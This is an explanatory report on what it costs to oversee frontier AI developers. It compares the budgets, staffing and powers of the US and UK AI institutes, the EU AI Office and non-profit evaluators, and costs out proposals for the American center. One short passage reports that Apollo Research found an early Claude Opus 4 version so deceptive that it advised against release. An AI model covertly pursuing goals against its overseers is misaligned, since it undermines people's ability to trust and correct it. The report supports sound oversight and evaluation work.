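# Paying for oversight of frontier AI developers: what it costs and how many developers a budget can cover

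## What oversight of AI developers consists of, and why the budget limits it

Oversight of frontier AI developers is the work outsiders do to find out whether the companies building the most capable AI models are building them safely. The outsiders may be civil servants, private firms or charities. They test models, read companies' internal documents, check whether companies keep their safety promises, and investigate when something goes wrong. Financial auditors and food inspectors do similar work in older industries, usually with clearer legal powers and more experience of what to look for.

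A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or other organization that trains one. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best model on a broad set of capability tests. It also counts companies that significantly extend an existing frontier model as frontier developers, but not the far larger number that only build products on someone else's model. Several laws instead set the cut-off by the computation used in training or by the company's revenue.

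There is no agreed list of frontier AI developers. Government testers have examined, or arranged to examine, models from American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft. With Meta and the stronger Chinese laboratories, the total in late 2026 is probably between ten and fifteen. It can change within months, because a company that stops advancing for a year is no longer at the frontier. These developers are far fewer than the banks or restaurants an ordinary inspectorate handles, but overseers still have to choose among them because the work is expensive and they have little money.

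### Who the overseers are

Most of the public money goes to government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the official mission of giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. By July 2026, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, employed over 100 technical staff and signed access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of the UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2026). It needs those agreements because it has no direct regulatory powers. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also tests by voluntary agreement. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, notes that neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty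 to listen to it.

Licensed private verifiers, also called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would examine developers under a government licence. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license and supervise the verifiers and would require every frontier company to retain one. Companies would not have to follow their verifier's recommendations. The bill was still a discussion draft in the summer of 2026.

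No licence or statute gives non-profit evaluators authority over developers, so they see only what a developer agrees to show them. A well-known example is METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which measures how long and complicated a task an AI model can complete without human help. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, with the developer able to influence the evaluation's timing and scope and the publication of its results.

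### What the money buys

An overseer has to spend some money before it examines any developer. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, someone has to build a realistic network, decide what counts as a break-in, try the test on older models and on people, and build a harder test when every new model passes. Auditors also need a written standard of good practice to check companies against, and writing it takes the same effort whether it applies to three companies or thirty. These are fixed costs, which do not depend on how many developers the overseer covers. Overseers can share some of them. For example, UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and others elsewhere now use it as a reference.

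Other spending grows with each company overseen. Tests take computing power and staff time for every model, so a developer that releases five models a year costs more to oversee than a developer that releases one. Reading internal safety documents takes longer than one might expect. Brundage and colleagues list governance records, details of the training process, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. Some of this is sensitive enough that part of the audit team would have to read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditing compliance uses much of the same material.

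Incident investigation is hard to budget for because nobody knows in advance how many incidents will occur in a year. An overseer can hold money in reserve or pull people off planned work when an incident occurs. Planned work also has to be repeated, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them, and a correct finding can become misleading within weeks. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

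Public bodies also have duties that don't involve domestic developers. CAISI tests foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risk. When the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI needs, it began by sorting the centre's assigned tasks into four groups and costing them. That is a better method than dividing the total budget by the number of companies, which treats every dollar as if it were spent on examining developers.

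### Evaluation, audit and assessment

People in the field use these three words loosely, and a budget that pays for one may not pay for the others. For example, suppose a company called Northlight is about to release a model called N5.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Outside testers have N5 attack ten simulated company networks, and it breaks into six of them unaided. They also pose as criminals asking for help and record how often N5 refuses. The evaluation produces these measurements but does not determine whether six break-ins out of ten are cause for concern.

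An audit is a check by an outside party of whether a developer follows stated rules, its own or the law's. In its published safety policy, Northlight promises to offer only to vetted customers any model that breaks into eight or more of the ten networks, to test the exact version it releases, and to let no more than 40 employees copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want). N5 broke into six, so the policy allows an unrestricted release. But the auditor reads the test logs and access records and finds two breaches: Northlight tested a version three weeks older than the one it is about to release, and 65 accounts can copy the weights. Testing N5 from outside would not have revealed either breach.

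An assessment, as the term is used here, is an outside judgement of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Suppose Northlight fixes both breaches and the auditor is satisfied. The assessor then asks why the policy sets the threshold at eight networks out of ten. If a model that gets into six could already help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, Northlight complies fully with a policy that is too weak. A company can also have a good policy and ignore it.

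An evaluation needs access to the model, computers and people who can build tests. An audit needs records and the company's cooperation in handing them over. An assessment draws on the results of both and on the judgement of people who know the risks well, who are scarce and hard to replace with a checklist. Brundage and colleagues define these terms differently. They use "assessment" as the umbrella term, and their frontier AI audit covers both checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It would therefore include much of what Northlight's evaluators and assessor did. A price for "an audit" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of audit it covers.

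### How the budgets compare

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public, so its spending is unusually easy to see. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, updated the accounts to the end of September. Operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's report on the filing, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The AI Security Institute, which has to test the models of Anthropic and its competitors, gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $64 million over nine months, so Anthropic spent more than 500 times the institute's funding.

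The gap has been widening. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Subtracting both from the nine-month total leaves about $6.4 billion for the first quarter, so quarterly spending nearly tripled in six months. At the third-quarter rate, the company spends about $190 million a day, and UK AISI's annual funding would cover roughly eleven hours of that. The American centre's regular allocation of $10 million a year (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*) would cover a little over an hour.

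These ratios give only a rough sense of scale. More than half of the nine-month total, $18.8 billion, went on computing power and infrastructure, which Anthropic uses to train models and run them for paying customers, and an overseer does neither. The total also includes sales costs and $2.1 billion for a charitable donation programme. The £66 million probably understates what UK AISI can draw on, because the institute separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Overseers do not need to match developers' spending, but the gap matters for hiring, because the two compete for many of the same specialists, and for workload, if a developer's extra spending leads to more models and more frequent updates to examine.

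Some evidence suggests that an overseer's budget affects what it finds. Transformer reported that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model reports, neither of which a bigger budget would have prevented.

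### Coverage and depth

What a given budget achieves depends on which developers the overseer chooses to examine (coverage) and how closely it examines each one (depth).

In the shallowest form of oversight, testers use the same product that any customer can buy, and most outside scrutiny today is roughly of this kind. Deeper oversight might include access to the model before release or to a copy with its safeguards switched off, and then to internal records and staff interviews. In the deepest form, the overseer has its own people working inside the company. Brundage and colleagues divide this range into four "AI Assurance Levels" and place the best current practice at level one. At level two, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole. At level four, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but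 Brundage and colleagues consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Cost tends to rise with each level because the auditor takes less on trust and checks more directly.

The number of developers an overseer can cover is its budget minus its fixed costs, divided by the cost per developer at the chosen depth. For example, an overseer with $20 million might spend $8 million on building tests and writing standards, leaving $12 million for examinations (all figures here are invented). If a light examination costs $1 million a year, the overseer can cover twelve developers, perhaps the whole frontier. If a close examination costs $4 million, it can cover three. It could also examine two developers closely and four lightly, leaving the other six unexamined. Anyone setting or judging a budget therefore has to consider which developers it would cover, how closely, and which it would leave out.

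There are decent arguments for favoring either depth or coverage. Depth matters because what a company shows the public can mislead, and because developers may use some of their most dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products don't reach them. Coverage matters because an overseer that sees many companies can compare them and pass good practice from one to another. Brundage and colleagues add that partial participation is unfair, because the responsible companies bear the burden while the public stays exposed to the companies with the weakest practices.

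Overseers can ease the trade-off but not remove it. Automation should make some of the work cheaper, though some costs will always remain. Institutes can also divide the work. UK AISI and CAISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, although Transformer's account suggests that the British side has made more use of it. More money helps little where the main shortage is of access, staff or time before a release.

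Brundage and colleagues propose level one as the baseline for frontier AI generally and level two as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. That seems a sensible way to spend a limited budget. But the overseer has to choose which companies to examine closely before it has examined any of them that way, and from outside it can judge how capable a company's AI is more easily than how careless the company is.

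## What oversight bodies spend now and whom they examine

The bodies that examine frontier developers have very unequal budgets, and those with more legal power don't necessarily have more money. Britain's institute has £66 million a year but cannot compel a company to do anything. The European Commission can fine the largest companies billions of euros but has no separate budget for examining them. The American center gets $10 million, though most of the developers are in the United States.

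### What Congress gives the American center

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does much other AI work. In an April letter to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 co-signers put NIST's funding for AI research and measurement at $55 million, including CAISI's $10 million. Using the $55 million as the American budget for overseeing frontier AI would overstate that budget more than fivefold.

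Transformer's figure for the year is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which federal agencies can draw on to update their technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) explains that the fund used to accept partial repayment fairly readily but has prioritized full repayment since May 2025, with possible exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and IT projects. If CAISI has to repay everything, the loan only brings spending forward. If it repaid in five equal yearly installments, for example, it would owe $2 million a year, a fifth of its current appropriation. The $10 million appropriation is therefore a better guide to what the center can count on, though $15 million is a fair figure for what it can spend this year.

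For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials. The figure of $27 million that also circulates is probably the same $17 million increase added to the $10 million appropriation. Most of the tasks attached to the money involve testing models, both commercial systems (including for cyber, chemical and biological threats) and frontier models from China. The request also covers promoting the adoption of American AI abroad. It contains no item for checking whether American developers follow their own safety policies, so even the full $28 million would pay mainly for evaluations, not audits.

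The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That could also hurt CAISI if it relies on the laboratories for staff or equipment.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered "up to $15,000,000", about half of what the administration wanted. That amount is a ceiling, and it also has to cover a new grant program for AI chip security and ways to verify where chips are. The committee did not say how large the grants should be, but if they took $5 million, CAISI would have at most $10 million for everything else, the same as before. The committee also told NIST to write a security framework for AI systems in federal agencies and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and named no extra money for either. By comparison, its report allows up to $8 million to help credential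 first responders who fly drones.

There is no Senate figure for CAISI to compare with the House's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI only as one of several fields that the money should support. Congress usually settles sums this small in a committee's explanatory report, which is where the House's figure came from, so we can learn almost nothing about the center from the NIST total. The bill text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) printed on November 12 is still marked as a draft for the committee's own use.

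None of this is law yet. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced by mid-November whether or when the committee would debate its bills, and that the stopgap law funding the government expires on December 11. The stopgap holds military construction funding largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same applies to the Commerce Department, CAISI will get about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. Any increase will arrive partway through the fiscal year, which makes it harder to spend on permanent staff.

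A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously, but appropriators would still have to grant the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

### A center without a director or public reports

Chris Fall became CAISI's director after the White House removed his predecessor in April. He resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Raman also runs the rest of NIST. The center still had no permanent director in November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

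By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center was called the AI Safety Institute before it became CAISI, and most of the budget documents for 2027 call it CAISI.

The center also became less transparent. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The administration halted the center's model reports in June, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that it is still testing frontier models. That may well be true, but readers can no longer count the reports to see what $10 million buys.

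Two accounts based on unnamed sources suggest that the center's staff may be starting to answer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

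Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that are awkward for the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. In the short run, moving three senior people out would hurt a center this small, even if its appropriation went up.

### The British institute

UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation and 5.7 times the $15 million that includes the loan. The first ratio is close to the Associated Press report that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, and the second is close to Transformer's report that UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI.

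UK AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, so it has somewhat less than twice as much to spend per person. Some of that money goes to research grants for outside groups, so not all of the difference is spent on equipping its testers better.

The institute also seems to have more influence within its own government than CAISI has. Transformer describes it as feeding into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These connections cost little and probably affect how useful the institute's findings are.

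### The EU, Canada, Japan and California

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that supply these models in Europe, test the models itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the American center nor the British institute can do any of this. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other things, such as research policy and encouraging businesses to adopt AI, so dividing 125 by the number of developers would greatly overstate the attention each one gets. Because the office is a department and not a separate agency, the Commission's budget doesn't show its costs separately.

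Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. That is close to what the United States spends. The Canadian institute mostly funds and conducts research. Japan's institute, which opened in February 2024 inside a government IT agency, has published guides on how to evaluate AI systems and how to attack them in tests. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand anything over.

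California regulates developers without testing their models. Under a law in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Department of Justice requested $4.3 million for lawyers and investigators to enforce the law. That amount is more than two-fifths of CAISI's yearly appropriation. A budget that covers only testing leaves out these enforcement costs.

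### The non-profits

METR is funded by donations. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Its largest publicly known grant is about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding program, in 2024. METR is spending that grant over several years.

Apollo Research, a small independent team in London, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals against the wishes of the people in charge. In 2025 Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deceptive behavior that it advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic released a later one.

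The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for audits but doesn't carry them out. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was meant to pay for 14 staff over two years. The full $13 million would be $6.5 million a year, which is about two-thirds of CAISI's appropriation and about $460,000 per person including overheads.

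The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, since some are yearly budgets and others are requests or grants that cover several years.

| Body | Money and date | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | None; companies volunteer |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (about $86 million), 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | None; companies volunteer |
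| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's general budget | More than 125, 2025 | Can demand documents, test models and fine |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | | None |
| California Department of Justice | $4.3 million requested, for a law in force since January 2026 | | Can seek penalties in court |
| METR | About $17 million over several years, granted in 2024 | | None |
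| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, of a $13 million goal for two years | 14 planned | None |

### Whose models they have examined

OpenAI and Anthropic have had the most outside scrutiny. In 2026, UK AISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In 2025, METR reviewed GPT-5 with OpenAI's cooperation, and Apollo tested Claude Opus 4. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models in 2026, days before the government's export controls took the model offline.

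Google, Microsoft and xAI come next, though the evidence is weaker. All three had testing agreements with CAISI, but the agreements only permit tests. They don't show whether the center ran any or how thorough they were, and there has been little chance of finding out since the halt on reports. METR did measure xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test the models without the companies' permission. CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025, and METR has tested models from both DeepSeek and Alibaba. But no outside overseer has reported reading DeepSeek's internal safety records.

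Meta is the most notable American developer missing from the CAISI agreements that Transformer names. Amazon and the French company Mistral are missing too. Their models may still have been tested. UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, and some of those could be Meta's. But that total is a poor measure of how many developers are covered, because 30 models could come from 15 developers or from five.

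Overseers concentrate to some extent on the most capable companies, but the record would look much the same if they examined whichever companies let them in. OpenAI and Anthropic are both close to the frontier and relatively willing to be tested, so their records fit either explanation. Meta is a more useful case because it has the money and talent to build frontier models, and its thinner public record fits better with overseers examining whoever lets them in. This is weak evidence, because a company and a government can also agree to test in private.

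The published findings have a similar problem. The vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI appear in the developers' own safety documents, so the developers had a say in what the public learned. None are credited to CAISI, which might mean that it found none, that it had less access or time, or that the companies left its findings out. Counting known vulnerabilities by company would be even more misleading, because the developers that open their models to testers would look the most dangerous.

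Examining a model doesn't guarantee influence over decisions about it either. Chris Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, but Transformer concluded that CAISSI's evaluations had little effect on the decision to restrict it, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. CAISSI has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before release, but for now the developers decide how much access it gets.

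## Estimate what a national agency needs

The amount the American center needs is not settled. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment authorizing $100 million a year for it, instead of the $20 million in his own bill. He withdrew the amendment because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

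Several groups have published estimates anyway, ranging from $26 million to $155 million a year. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what the center should do. The 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) is the easiest to break down.

### From a task list to a budget

The first step is to list the tasks. IFP took them from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the center. The plan alone gives CAISI seventeen tasks, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. These are recommendations, not legal duties, so a budgeter must decide how many of them to fund. Someone who thinks a testing center shouldn't organize hackathons, for example, will arrive at a lower figure than IFP did.

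The next step is to estimate staffing. IFP spoke with people at leading evaluation organizations and compared its numbers with staffing at peers such as UK AISI. This step takes the most judgment, and the later arithmetic multiplies any mistake in it.

IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and administration, which gives $351,360 per person. The multiplier is based on NIST's accounts, in which internal running costs are 1.78 times salaries. IFP then added 10 percent for other overhead, and budgeted a further 10 percent of the resulting total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

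The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* lists costs for four areas of work that add up to $52 million, but its total is $84 million. A reader can reconstruct the other $32 million from the rules above and the report's total staff of 184. Dividing the four costs by $351,360 per person gives almost exactly 10, 70, 39 and 29 people. The four figures therefore seem to cover only the 148 staff who do the work, and the other 36 would be managers and support staff.

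| Item | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | 10 | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | 39 | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | 29 | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, operations and other support | 36 | $12.6 million |
| Other overhead (10% of staff costs) | | $6.5 million |
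| Contracts and grants (10% of staff costs plus overhead) | | $7.1 million |
| Computing (8% of staff costs plus overhead) | | $5.7 million |
| Total | 184 | $83.9 million |

The reconstruction comes within $0.1 million of IFP's total, so it is probably right. However, IFP assumed six to ten technical staff for each support worker, and 148 technical staff to 36 support staff is only about four to one. At six to one, the center would need 25 support staff and about $79 million. IFP may have applied its ratio separately to several kinds of support staff, which would explain the difference.

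Every later line is a percentage of staff costs, so the estimate is the number of staff multiplied by about $456,000. The number of frontier developers is not an input. If five new developers reached the frontier next year, the total would change only if the agency decided to hire more testers.

### What the smaller version leaves out

IFP also costed a "limited" center at $26 million a year, which would pay for 57 people at the same rates. The center would still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and backdoors in Chinese models. It would also write basic standards, meet with outsiders twice a year, and send a small team to international standards bodies.

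It would not run hackathons or do joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would have little capacity to guide intelligence collection on foreign AI, or to help set up a planned body for banks and utilities to warn each other about AI-enabled attacks. It could not add AI incidents to industry's emergency standards or help protect AI companies' secrets from theft.

The limited center differs more from the full one than this list shows. In the full center, 109 people build tests and standards, monitor AI progress or run evaluations. The limited center would have only 57 employees in total, just over half that number. It could test for the same main risks, but with fewer tests and less often.

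Neither version includes a team to audit developers.

### Why the other estimates differ

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a defense think tank in Washington, used the same method and estimated $59.2 million a year. That covers 100 staff at $342,000 each, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. CNAS planned for 84 fewer people than IFP but almost three times as much outside spending. The two groups disagree to some extent about whether the center should do the work itself or pay others to do it.

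The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much more ambitious center called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, without breaking down the amount.

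| Estimate | Yearly cost | Setup cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | $26 million | None listed | About 57, at IFP's rates |
| CNAS | $59.2 million | None listed | 100 |
| IFP, equipped | $84 million | None listed | 184 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | 80–150 technical |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | None listed | Not specified |

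Secure computing probably explains most of the setup cost. Testers can do much of their work by sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers, but some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which the testers would have to protect from foreign intelligence services. The federation therefore wants a facility that has no connection to outside networks and meets the highest level of the RAND Corporation's security scale. According to the memo, no existing data center or AI company meets that level, so some of the money would pay for working out how to reach it.

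The chips are a small part of the setup cost. The proposed cluster has 128 to 512 of them, compared with the 16,000 used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. Assuming each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and cabling, 512 would cost about $26 million, less than a fifth of the lowest setup figure.

The center could save this money by running its tests on the developers' premises. But some tests use secret material, such as questions about nuclear weapon design, and the government may not want to share it with a company. Without its own secure site or one borrowed from another agency, the center would have to leave out some of the tests that only a government can do.

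The proposals also differ on emergency response. The federation wants CAISI+ to warn the president and the National Security Council directly when an AI system poses a severe threat, and its director to be able to call emergency meetings. That requires on-call staff who have clearances and know the models well. IFP's full version has threat analysts but no standing emergency team.

An agency might save money by calling in outside experts during a crisis, since most experts work for companies, universities and nonprofits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the government's hiring and clearance rules make this hard to do at short notice. A reserve of outside experts would therefore need some money even in quiet years, to vet people and keep their clearances current.

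Research accounts for much of the remaining gap. CAISI+ would fund and carry out work on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and 40 to 60 percent of its staff would do evaluations and research. IFP's full version has only ten people for bringing outside expertise into government and $7 million for all contracts and grants.

The federation's staffing shares imply that about 70 percent of employees would be technical, so 80 to 150 technical staff means roughly 114 to 214 employees in total. At IFP's $456,000 each, they would cost $52 million to $98 million. This rough calculation leaves $15 million of the federation's yearly figure at the low end and $57 million at the high end, presumably for the secure site, outside research and higher pay.

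The draft Act's center would spend its money differently. The Act gives the center's director 27 duties, which include testing foreign models, studying how to detect AI-generated content and keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. Another is supervising the private verifiers who would audit developers. The center would have to license them, set conflict-of-interest rules, review their reports and refer violations to the attorney general. It would also have to review every safety incident that a developer reports.

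At IFP's rates, $100 million would pay for about 219 people, only 35 more than in IFP's full version. That could be enough to supervise a handful of verifiers, but it seems less likely to cover the rest of the list as well. The draft would let the center charge fees to verifiers and large developers, which could add to the $100 million.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, known as the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Digital Policy Alert, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026). It would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department periodic summaries of risks from models they use internally. Experts would need to read those reports too.

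IFP now calls its $84 million estimate a minimum. Its later report proposes new jobs for CAISI, such as placing staff inside frontier companies and paying for some of the companies' safety research, but gives no new cost figure for them. The report also cites a recommendation of $50 million to $100 million a year from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Four groups with different politics have reached similar figures, which is mildly reassuring, but their estimates are not independent. All four start from much the same list of tasks, and IFP and CNAS use nearly the same cost per person.

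### Setup and running costs

Setup costs make the federation's CAISI+ more expensive than IFP's center over five years, even though its low-end running cost is less, at $67 million a year compared with $84 million. Including setup, CAISI+ would cost at least $490 million over five years, or $98 million a year, compared with $420 million for IFP's center. At the high end, it would cost $1.05 billion, or $210 million a year. These totals are somewhat too high, because a new agency doesn't reach its full running cost in its first year.

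A single grant can pay for a building, but staff need to know that their salaries will continue. IFP points to a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund could help equip a laboratory, but even the cheapest version of CAISI+ would use several years of its money.

An agency also needs time to build its capacity. The federation planned to borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the first six months, start building after a year and reach full capacity after 18 months or more, which it hoped would be by early 2027. Congress has appropriated nothing on that scale, and a program that began in January 2027 would reach full capacity in mid-2028 at the earliest. The draft Act's section on the center would expire three years after enactment, and few officials would want to start a secure building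 that might open shortly before the center closes.

IFP's estimate also includes a setup cost, though IFP doesn't treat it as one. Most of the center's early technical work would be building tests, and IFP expects some of the engineers building them to move to other work once the first set is finished. If that happened, the same $84 million would pay for more examinations in the third year than in the first.

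### Where IFP's assumptions are weak

IFP uses one salary for everyone and acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The overestimate for administrators is small. Paying the 36 support staff $120,000 each instead of $195,200 would save $2.7 million in salaries.

The second error depends on how far the government tries to compete with industry. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that ordinary federal employees can earn at most $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer at the AI companies it examined earns over $500,000. Raising 60 senior people to the federal limit would add $3.3 million. Paying them $500,000 would add $18.3 million and bring the total to about $102 million, but current law doesn't normally allow it. The draft Act would let CAISI pay its technical experts above the ordinary scale,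 according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, but only up to the vice president's salary, which is still far below $500,000.

So the flat salary is not a serious problem for the estimate. Salaries at the center may be lower than IFP assumed, since CNAS found that the highest salary in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluations was $164,000. The greater risk is that the center gets its $84 million but can't fill the posts.

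IFP may also have counted some overhead twice. CNAS's multiplier of 1.8 adds 30 percent for benefits and 50 percent for indirect costs, so it already includes overhead. IFP's multiplier comes from NIST's total internal running costs, so it should include overhead too. Without the additional 10 percent, IFP's total would fall by $7.6 million to about $76 million.

The computing share of IFP's budget is harder to justify, because it would cover renting a cluster of about the right size but not a secure one. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, $5.7 million would keep about 217 chips running all year, which is within the federation's range of 128 to 512.

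IFP's formula ties computing to payroll, so the computing budget rises when the center hires a lawyer but not when a new model costs three times as much to run. IFP explains that testers need to try different setups to bring out a model's full abilities, and that takes many runs. CNAS allowed $5 million for computing at a center with little more than half the staff, or about $50,000 per person compared with IFP's $31,000. If computing cost four times IFP's figure, the total would rise by $17 million to about $101 million, still much less than the top of the federation's range.

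The least convincing assumption is that the tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". Models have been improving too quickly for that. CNAS found that the best score on SimpleBench, a test of basic reasoning, rose from 41.7 to 62.4 percent over about 180 days in 2025. At that rate, a test on which the best model starts at about 40 percent would stop being useful in about a year and a half. Some tests should last longer, especially those that look for specific hidden flaws rather than measure general ability, but even these need regular work because attackers change their methods.

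If the tests quickly stop being useful, the 70 people who build them can never move to other work. If IFP was counting on half of them to help run evaluations later, hiring 35 others instead would add about $16 million a year. This would be the most likely reason for the $84 million to be too low, even if Congress added no new duties.

### The comparison with Britain

IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on UK AISI. That figure seems much too high. British public spending is more than £1.3 trillion a year, so UK AISI's £66 million is at most 0.0051 percent of it. CNAS put CAISI's 2025 funding at 0.00014 percent of the federal budget, which implies a budget of about $7.1 trillion. The British share of that would be about $360 million.

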